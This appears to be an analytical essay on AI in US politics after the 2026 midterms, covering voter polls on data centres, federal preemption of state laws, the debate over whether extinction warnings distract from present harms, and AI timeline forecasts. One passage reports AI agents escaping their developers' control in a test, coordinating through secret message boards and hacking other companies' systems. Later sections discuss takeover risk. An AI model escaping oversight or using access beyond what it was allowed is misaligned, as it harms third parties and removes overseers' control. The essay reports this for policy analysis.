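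Both kinds of question are also biased. Naming AI reminds people of it, and it's easy to agree that it matters. Asking people for a single issue can hide concern about AI, since someone who expects a chatbot to take her job may well answer "the economy", and someone who resents technology billionaires may say "corruption". The last row of the table isn't evidence either way. *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, lists the six options, and AI isn't among them, so voters couldn't have chosen it however much they cared.

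Salience is harder to measure than either kind of question suggests. The ideal measure would be how many people would have voted differently if the candidates had swapped positions on AI. The closest evidence is from CBS, which found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so the issue mattered to them, but less than party.

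A small number of voters who cared more about AI could still have decided a race. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his campaign and won his Senate seat by about 223,000 votes. He would have lost if 112,000 of his voters, roughly 2.4% of everyone who voted, had chosen his opponent. National polls can't show whether data centres swayed that many voters in one state, so the claim that AI won him the seat is plausible but unproven.

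Ballots that asked only about data centres show opinion on the issue more clearly, because voters didn't have to weigh it against prices or party. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them, presumably on a slightly different definition. Such measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the margin overstates national opposition. But CBS found majorities against new data centres in cities, suburbs and rural areas of the states it examined.

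### Electricity bills and extinction

Candidates mostly campaigned on concerns close to voters' everyday lives. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, appealed to voters' unease about data centres, as did several Democrats who won House seats in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Others ran against technology billionaires. After the election Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, promised to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires".

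Americans were seriously worried about energy prices, though AI was not the main reason. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), 74% were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy, up from 43% in January, before the war with Iran. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Fear for one's own job was less common. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before.

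Researchers who worry about the long run stress different dangers, such as AI systems escaping human control or a small group using them to seize power. These dangers did come up. Jon Ossoff, re-elected to the Senate from Georgia, said in his victory speech that technology magnates "build bunkers" while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. His point was at least as much about billionaires as about extinction, which probably made it more effective.

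Whether concerns about data centres and electricity help reduce the risk of losing control of AI depends on the remedy. If a town refuses a data centre, the company can usually build it in the next county and release the same model a few months later. Refusals would slow AI only if they became so common that companies ran short of sites. A company can also answer complaints about electricity by paying for its own power station, which might calm the anger without reducing the risk of losing control of the model.

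Some rules serve both purposes, so voters can support them without agreeing about superintelligence. If developers have to report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models, a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about deception both learn something useful. Foushee has promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal standards for transparency.

The election also changed what politicians fear. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to worry more about angry voters than about pro-AI spending. If he is right, a lawmaker who has never thought about extinction may still vote for safety tests. Herd's hope for the 2028 primaries depends on a similar effect.

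This kind of help could also make AI safety a partisan issue. It used to be close to what Hanson meant by a sideways pull on the rope, a question on which few people had taken sides. Now two networks with more than $100 million between them are trying to influence it, and many Democrats have made the industry a partisan target. In July, 51% of people agreed with neither party on AI, so the parties had not yet divided most of the public. If they do, Republicans who might have supported testing may oppose it because Democrats want it, and advocates need Republican votes.

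### The fight over state laws

Leading the Future mainly wants Congress to override state AI laws, a step known as preemption. Supporters argue that a model is the same product in every state, so complying with dozens of different laws costs a lot and adds little safety. They say small companies can afford the lawyers less easily than Google can. They also argue that AI affects trade and national security, which are federal responsibilities.

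Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not, and they fear that Congress would replace the state laws with weak rules or none. Their worry is reasonable, because an override takes effect at once, while a federal safety regime needs staff, money and years of rule-making.

Much depends on whether federal law sets a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they can't. Under a ceiling, even a weak federal standard would be the strictest rule in the country. People who want strict regulation might still accept a ceiling if it were high enough. Those mainly concerned about extinction have particular reason to consider that trade, because a strong national rule on dangerous models could matter more to them than fifty state laws about hiring software. The danger is that Congress would fix the ceiling before anyone knows what rules the models of 2030 will require.

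Earlier attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill, and supporters later tried unsuccessfully to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A president can order such challenges without Congress, but cancelling the laws takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

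### What the new Congress can do

The new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed Democrats with 54 Senate seats and Republicans with 44 on the morning after the election, with two undecided. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority prolong debate. Democrats could reach 56 seats at most, so they would need at least four Republican votes to pass any AI law. They would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, which in the Senate means 67 votes, including at least 11 Republicans.

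Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The same threshold applies to the national rulebook his group wants. NDTV Profit observes that a determined opponent can stop a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass one, which usually favours an industry that wants to be left alone. On federal preemption of state AI laws, it favours the industry's opponents, because those laws stay in force if Congress does nothing. An override already needs Democratic votes in the outgoing Republican Senate, and from January its supporters will also have to persuade Democratic leaders to schedule a vote.

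The Senate can pass some budget measures by a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that have little to do with taxes or spending. Those rules would almost certainly exclude a licensing system for advanced models. A tax on data centres might qualify, though Trump could veto that too.

A Democratic majority can investigate without anyone's permission, because the majority party chairs every committee and committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. The committees could start with the administration's unpublished framework for AI companies and ask officials what evidence the June order against Anthropic's models was based on.

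Congress must also fund the government every year, and it can attach conditions to the money. It could bar the Pentagon from spending anything on automated weapons that lack a named human commander. Trump could veto the whole bill, but he would risk shutting down the departments it funds. The Senate majority can also reject his nominees to the agencies that oversee AI. These are the usual tools of a Congress facing a hostile president, and they work better for exposing or restraining what he does than for creating new policy. A full system of safety rules would need Republican support or a different president.

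## Present harms from AI: do warnings about the future draw attention away from them?

Voters in November 2026 cared far more about prices than about extinction, but politicians, donors and researchers don't have to share their priorities. Many critics of the AI industry think that warnings about extinction or superintelligence have led these people to neglect harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and job loss. If this distraction claim is true, present harms get less concern, money or regulation than they would without the warnings. The claim could be true of money but not of concern, so each of the three needs its own evidence.

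### Who makes the claim, and how distraction would work

Timnit Gebru, who built her reputation on research into racial and social bias in AI, is one of the best-known people to argue that warnings about future AI draw attention away from present harms. She left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty, unreliable ones. She says they lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. For example, if a company's hiring software rejects applicants because of their race, a court can already apply discrimination law. But politicians who see AI as an unprecedented danger that needs new institutions may put less effort into enforcing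 the laws they have. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru has since objected on similar grounds to treating AI mainly as a national security issue, which can take decisions about it out of public debate.

Other critics are more concerned with who counts as an expert. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists assumed the people building the technology must know best, and ignored critics or treated them as token sceptics. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, goes further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. This would matter for regulation because, according to ITWeb's *We need AI governance,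 not superintelligence hype*, companies that influence which risks get attention, and whose expertise counts, can shape the rules without writing them.

The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that talk of runaway AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what it is told. It cites reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli military used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and other software to track them so that it could bomb them at home. This is a serious objection to the view that making AI obedient will make it safe.

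Institutions have also claimed that warnings about the future draw attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The House of Lords said apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That paper adds that warnings about both apocalyptic risks and immediate problems can overlook harm in poorer countries.

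The critics disagree about who benefits. Gebru thinks fear of superintelligence helps companies escape regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would protect it from competitors. Both call this regulatory capture, and both could be partly right, since an established company might want rules that are easy for it to meet and expensive for newcomers. But Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also complained that speculation about the future was drawing attention away from present problems, so at least one large AI company evidently saw no advantage in talk of extinction.

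### What warnings do to public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

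Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they rated all three. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers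 registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would look significant by chance alone.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
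| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is no consistent evidence that they made people less worried about present harms. The only result that supports the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). It didn't recur in the larger third study, where the published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect. A fall as large as the earlier one is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans. The study had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

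The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the same data that reading about existential risk clearly increases concern about immediate risks. That is too strong, because only the first study found a significant increase. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

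Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but thought the two would have about the same impact. That is strange if an existential catastrophe means everyone dies, and suggests the impact scale was fairly crude. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) got a more intuitive result in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, which surveyed 120 AI researchers and 400 American voters about 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging. The 120 researchers may not be typical of their field, since 8,000 were invited. Still, the survey suggests that people can worry about both kinds of risk at once without treating them as the same.

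The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and people who make AI risk their career might become more dismissive of other problems than a survey participant would. One commenter on the LessWrong post points out that stories about bias might reduce concern about extinction, even if warnings of extinction don't reduce concern about bias.

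The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of US voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet politicians in the midterms found it more useful to campaign on data centres. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had already argued that messages centred on extinction don't mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find nothing in them that relates to their own lives. If this is right, such messages compete poorly for the public's attention, though they may work better on officials and donors.

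### Agendas, budgets and expert time

Priorities can change even when opinions don't. A survey participant can rate every risk 9 out of 10, but a committee with time for only ten hearings on AI has to divide them among the risks. If it moves five of the ten from discrimination to extinction, discrimination gets half as many hearings, even though no member cares any less about it. If the committee finds time for ten more hearings, it can cover extinction without cutting any on discrimination. The distraction claim therefore depends on whether concern about the future increases the total effort that goes into addressing AI risks or only divides it differently.

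Funding for work on present harms seems to have grown after warnings of extinction became prominent in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute received $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for efforts focused on present harms. These figures make a collapse in funding implausible, but they don't show how the warnings affected it. ChatGPT had made donors more interested in AI generally, and these groups might have received even more without the debate about extinction.

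Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, used to accept the distraction argument but has publicly said he was wrong. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong post, he distinguishes individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the coalitions that lobby governments, and he thinks the evidence contradicts the claim in both cases. He says that since President Biden's 2023 order on AI, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. This is his political judgement rather than a measured result, but he has no obvious reason to favour the people who warn of extinction.

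Federal policy since then is harder to interpret. In 2026 the Trump administration's main interventions concerned a few very powerful models, especially those with strong hacking abilities, which is roughly what we would expect if the distraction claim were true. However, Trump had repealed Biden's order, including its provisions on bias and fraud, long before those models alarmed his officials. He repealed it because he wanted less regulation, so fear of superintelligence can't explain the loss of those provisions.

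The fight over state AI laws could provide a clearer test. If people who worry mainly about extinction gave up state rules on hiring software in exchange for a strict national rule on dangerous models, that would be a concrete case of distraction, because job applicants would lose legal protection they already have. So far, though, the pressure to override state laws has come mostly from the AI industry and its investors.

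There is less evidence about whether the warnings draw away experts' time. William MacAskill's move into preparing for AGI shows that prominent thinkers do change subject, but he had not been working on biased algorithms, so his move took nothing away from work on present harms. A computer science student choosing between research on fairness and research on extinction faces a real trade-off. Measuring the effect would require knowing what such students would have done if nobody had warned them about extinction.

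Supporters of the priority argument might not want to deny that warnings about the future draw attention away from present harms. If some effort has moved from work on AI bias to work on extinction risk, they will consider that a success, though someone who thinks that risk is close to zero will consider it a waste.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the argument in interviews and opinion columns, where it is rarely set out in full. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

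- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation;
- it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms. The conclusion follows logically, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

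Swoboda and colleagues cite a rise in funding for generative AI to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. They are right that nobody has shown the alarm caused the investment. It may still have contributed, since a company that claims to be close to superintelligence gives investors a reason to pay more for its shares.

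Swoboda and colleagues respond to the point about executives by arguing that rich companies dominate policy debates anyway. Tobacco and energy companies, for example, had plenty of influence while playing down the dangers of their products. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they blame that lobbying on the profit motive.

They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. In 2024 Google took an image generator offline because its pictures were biased and inaccurate, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. These two incidents are weak evidence about a whole industry. The publicity around Coxon's resignation looks more like the pattern critics describe, although he was accusing his former employers of recklessness.

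The claim about politicians was the weakest when Swoboda and colleagues examined it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Biden's order had covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. The claim has since become more plausible, because Newsom signed a weaker safety bill in 2025 and federal officials spent much of 2026 on the most powerful models.

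The second premise fails as a general rule. More investment can pay for work on present problems, and a law about present harms may also reduce future ones. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Developers who worry about bias might spend their time removing prejudiced text from training data, for example, and this might do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", while allowing that there may be some. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but readers can check the argument for themselves.)

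The reconstruction is also easier to refute than it needed to be, because its first premise requires all four effects. A critic could drop three of them and argue only that executives use fear of future AI to win self-regulation. The reply that executives would have sought self-regulation anyway defends the people who warn of extinction, but it doesn't answer a critic whose complaint is about the executives.

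### Present AI as a cause of future catastrophe

If AI's present harms make a future catastrophe more likely, the two concerns compete much less. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that present harms do raise this risk. They use Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A risk factor, in his terms, makes such a catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond. For example, a war between great powers might not threaten humanity's future by itself, but it could lead governments to develop new biological weapons.

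They describe several ways that AI that already existed in 2022 could have this effect. One involves the software that decides what people see on social media. It tends to promote whatever keeps them angry or engaged, which spreads falsehoods and makes political compromise harder. A divided public that distrusts its government will then respond worse to a pandemic, as the misinformation about Covid suggested. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an extremely dangerous pandemic this century and a 20% chance that society would fail to contain it, so the risk of disaster is 2%. If misinformation raises the chance of failure to 30%, the risk rises to 3%, even though AI did not create the disease.

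Surveillance is another way present harms could lead to future ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how Amazon's doorbell-camera company partnered with more than 2,000 American police departments, and how even stable democracies often fail to protect people's rights when they adopt such technology. In the worst case, surveillance could help a repressive government become permanent. Competition has the most direct connection to superintelligence, because companies or countries that get used to neglecting safety to win a race may do the same when they build AGI.

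These routes are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much any of them adds to the risk. They also leave out ways AI might reduce it, such as by helping scientists respond to a pandemic. Whether the surveillance route counts depends on the definition of "existential risk". Swoboda and colleagues use the term to mean extinction, which would exclude a permanent dictatorship.

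The overlap between work on present harms and work on future risks is also uneven. Limits on surveillance protect people now and would make a future seizure of power harder, so someone worried about either has reason to support them. Biased mortgage software is much harder to connect with human extinction, but a family denied a loan because of its race has suffered an injustice whether or not it affects anyone's survival. If campaigners justified all work on present harms as a way to prevent extinction, harms with no such connection would come last, and the critics would be right that warnings about the future draw attention away from them.

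### AI as a normal technology

The arguments so far mostly leave open how soon AI will transform the world. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that it will happen soon. They use "normal" to mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can keep it under control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and good computer security. A technology can be normal in their sense and still be important, as they think electricity and the internet are.

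Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from slowly reorganising institutions to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes could kill people. If they are right, p in the formula for a policy's value is small for any policy whose effects fall within the next few decades, and such a policy is worth about as much as it would be without transformative AI. Ordinary politics would then remain central, whereas the hedging argument defends it only as insurance. The main risks of AI would be discrimination, job losses, inequality and surveillance.

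Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophe from misaligned AI as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. More measurements soon ruled out an impact. By contrast, no amount of observation will show that nuclear war cannot happen. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce the uncertainty about speculative risks and to prefer policies that would help whichever view of AI is correct. They are wary of drastic measures that make sense only if superintelligence is coming.

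The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence much sooner, replied the same year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group disputes that adoption will be slow, noting that doctors, lawyers and programmers began using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. It also objects to putting speculative risks in a separate category and giving them less weight, because governments often have to act before they know whether a danger is real, and by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to prepare.

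The asteroid case supports the AI Futures Project on this point. Space agencies have agreed to issue an international warning whenever a sizeable asteroid has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, and they issued one for this asteroid. If the estimate had stayed at 2%, they would have needed to start planning a mission to deflect it years before they could be sure the mission was necessary. Whether to prepare depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and how long preparation takes. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that astronomers had a reliable way to calculate 2% and that nobody has one for superintelligence, but that is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, including a very low one.

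Events have since made part of the risk less speculative. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test in July 2026 and hacked the website of another company, Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had used secret message boards to plan the attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also hacked other companies. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the July attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

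Her estimate is an impression, and according to the article, the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's view also implies that better security might have prevented the attack. But loss of control now has victims, so it is a present harm as well as a future one. Narayanan and Kapoor also said that observation should settle how seriously to take such risks, and by that standard governments should take this one more seriously than they did in 2025.

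In a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, members of the two camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that it would not be normal after that. They also agreed that companies should accept more transparency and auditing, and that governments need to be able to follow what the industry is doing. Compromise is harder on who should have access to powerful models. Restricting them to a few licensed companies would make them harder for terrorists to obtain, but it would also give those companies more power and make it harder for outside researchers to check the models for bias.

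## Planning when the date of advanced AI is uncertain: forecasters, funders and governments

Forecasts published in 2026 for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to 2098, so anyone who funds a campaign, chooses a career or writes a law has to plan without knowing when it will arrive.

### What the forecasts predict

Much of the spread comes from people forecasting different things. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast two harder milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose on its own over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating"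 AI, which would beat leading experts at virtually every task and so could automate all white-collar work.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, asks about a general AI system that can pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, who were asked both when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people and when machines could automate every occupation.

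| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | 2028 to 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
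| Ord | AI that could take over the world or double the pace of science | 2038 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Automation of every occupation | 2098 |

The 2042 date for machines that are better than people at every task and the 2098 date for machines that can do every job come from the same survey. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, and a gap of 56 years makes little sense. The researchers don't know why it is so large. About 10% of the people they invited replied, and they think the survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies. The date for every task has moved earlier, though, from 2061 in the 2016 survey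 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest.

The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive this century, which the median panel member thought 80% likely. Together, the two figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an overall median some years later.

### Why the earliest forecasts moved

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They changed their minds mainly because of a report that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the researchers found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as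 before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be multiplying the pace of progress by roughly 1.7. Lifland and his co-authors use the same figure, though even under their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching it by November had been less than 4%. When they extended recent trends in several simple ways, most of the results put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These methods rely on overlapping evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for those dates than it appears.

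Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate is also sensitive to method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

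Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data about its own research later that month and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour neat tasks with clear answers, while real work is messy. He compares forecasts with the length of research task that OpenAI's systems can complete 80% of the time in actual use. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied.

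These are good reasons to doubt that 2027 is the most likely year, but sceptics have a worse recent record than enthusiasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since the progress they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. People who always predict rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid, so Todd's comparison can't show that they will be right next time.

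The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have also changed direction before. A new version of their model had delayed their date for full coding automation by three to five years, and by April they were moving it earlier again. A foundation that rewrote its strategy after each revision would have finished little.

### Probability times leverage

A funder can decide where to put the next grant without knowing when advanced AI will arrive. The expected value of preparing for a scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if the scenario comes true. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI arrives early and a 70% chance that it arrives later. If leverage is 2 for the early scenario and 1 for the later one, the expected values are 0.6 and 0.7, so a unit of effort does slightly more good in expectation when it is aimed at a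 later arrival.

early: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

later: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

Preparing for the later date is slightly better if the chance of early arrival is 30% and the leverage is 2. If the chance is 35% instead, preparing for the early date is better, with a value of 0.70 against 0.65. It is also better if the chance stays at 30% and the leverage rises to 2.5. With leverage of 2, the two options are equal when the chance of early arrival is one in three, and few people can tell a 30% chance from a 35% one.

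Larger differences of opinion do determine which scenario to prepare for. Someone who gives early arrival a 60% chance should prepare for it unless effort would do at least one and a half times as much good in the later scenario. Someone who gives it a 5% chance should prepare for it only if effort would do at least 19 times as much good in the early scenario. The calculation applies only to the next unit of effort. If a thousand people are already preparing for 2027 and ten for 2045, the eleventh person preparing for 2045 may achieve more than the thousand-and-first preparing for 2027.

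### Does effort count for more if AI comes soon?

People who want to make AI go well often argue that they should act as if advanced AI will come soon, because few others are preparing for that case and because AI takeover is more likely if there is less time to prevent it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both reasons but argues that other factors matter too. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

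If advanced AI arrives later, people will have more time to build up resources. The effective altruist community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and at those rates it would be two to six times its present size in eight years. People would also understand the problem better, and progress after full automation would probably be slower, which would give institutions more warning. But the field would be more crowded, so one more researcher would matter less. People worried about AI safety currently know many of those who run the leading AI companies, and they would lose the influence this gives them if governments or Chinese companies took the lead.

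Preventing an AI takeover is also more valuable if the future that follows is good. Forethought's Mia Taylor and William MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and not making irreversible mistakes about what to value. Taylor's estimate for 2027 was 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.21.

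| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order. MacAskill is much more pessimistic, mostly because he thinks it much less likely that people with good enough values will be in charge. Both rate a 2035 arrival as the best of the three, 30–50% better than 2027. They think a sudden arrival makes a coup more likely, while a very late one makes an authoritarian government more likely to dominate.

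Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to. Funders probably can't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects and untrained staff in a year or so. Funders should give more weight to dates nearer 2035.

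Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that these numbers are guesses. They had expected the latest date to look best, and they think estimates made on another day could have put 2027 first. Their more durable point is that how much someone can reduce a risk is only half of the calculation. The comparison covers only different ways of making AI go well. A donor can't use it to decide whether AI matters more than malaria or housing, so it doesn't test the priority argument.

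Forethought separates work that prevents an AI takeover from work that improves the future if no takeover happens, such as preventing coups or improving public debate. Much of the case for protecting checks on power rests on benefits of the second kind. Such work helps only if people remain in control, which Forethought considers more likely if AI arrives later. It therefore tentatively recommends that people doing this work plan for advanced AI arriving ten or more years from now.

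The date also affects which political work is worth doing. A candidate who wins a seat in a state legislature in 2028 might reach Congress in 2036. Helping that candidate could be very useful if the transition to advanced AI comes in 2045, but useless if it comes in 2027. Someone who expects advanced AI within a year has more reason to persuade the people already in office.

### Actions that suit any date

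In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who was then working on policy at OpenAI, doubted that better forecasts would change many decisions. He thought most of the necessary actions were the same whenever AGI arrived: governments needed competent staff and serious regulation, companies needed better ways to assess risk, and everyone needed more safety research. He had correctly expected language and image models to improve greatly between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this in advance had not helped his colleagues prepare very much.

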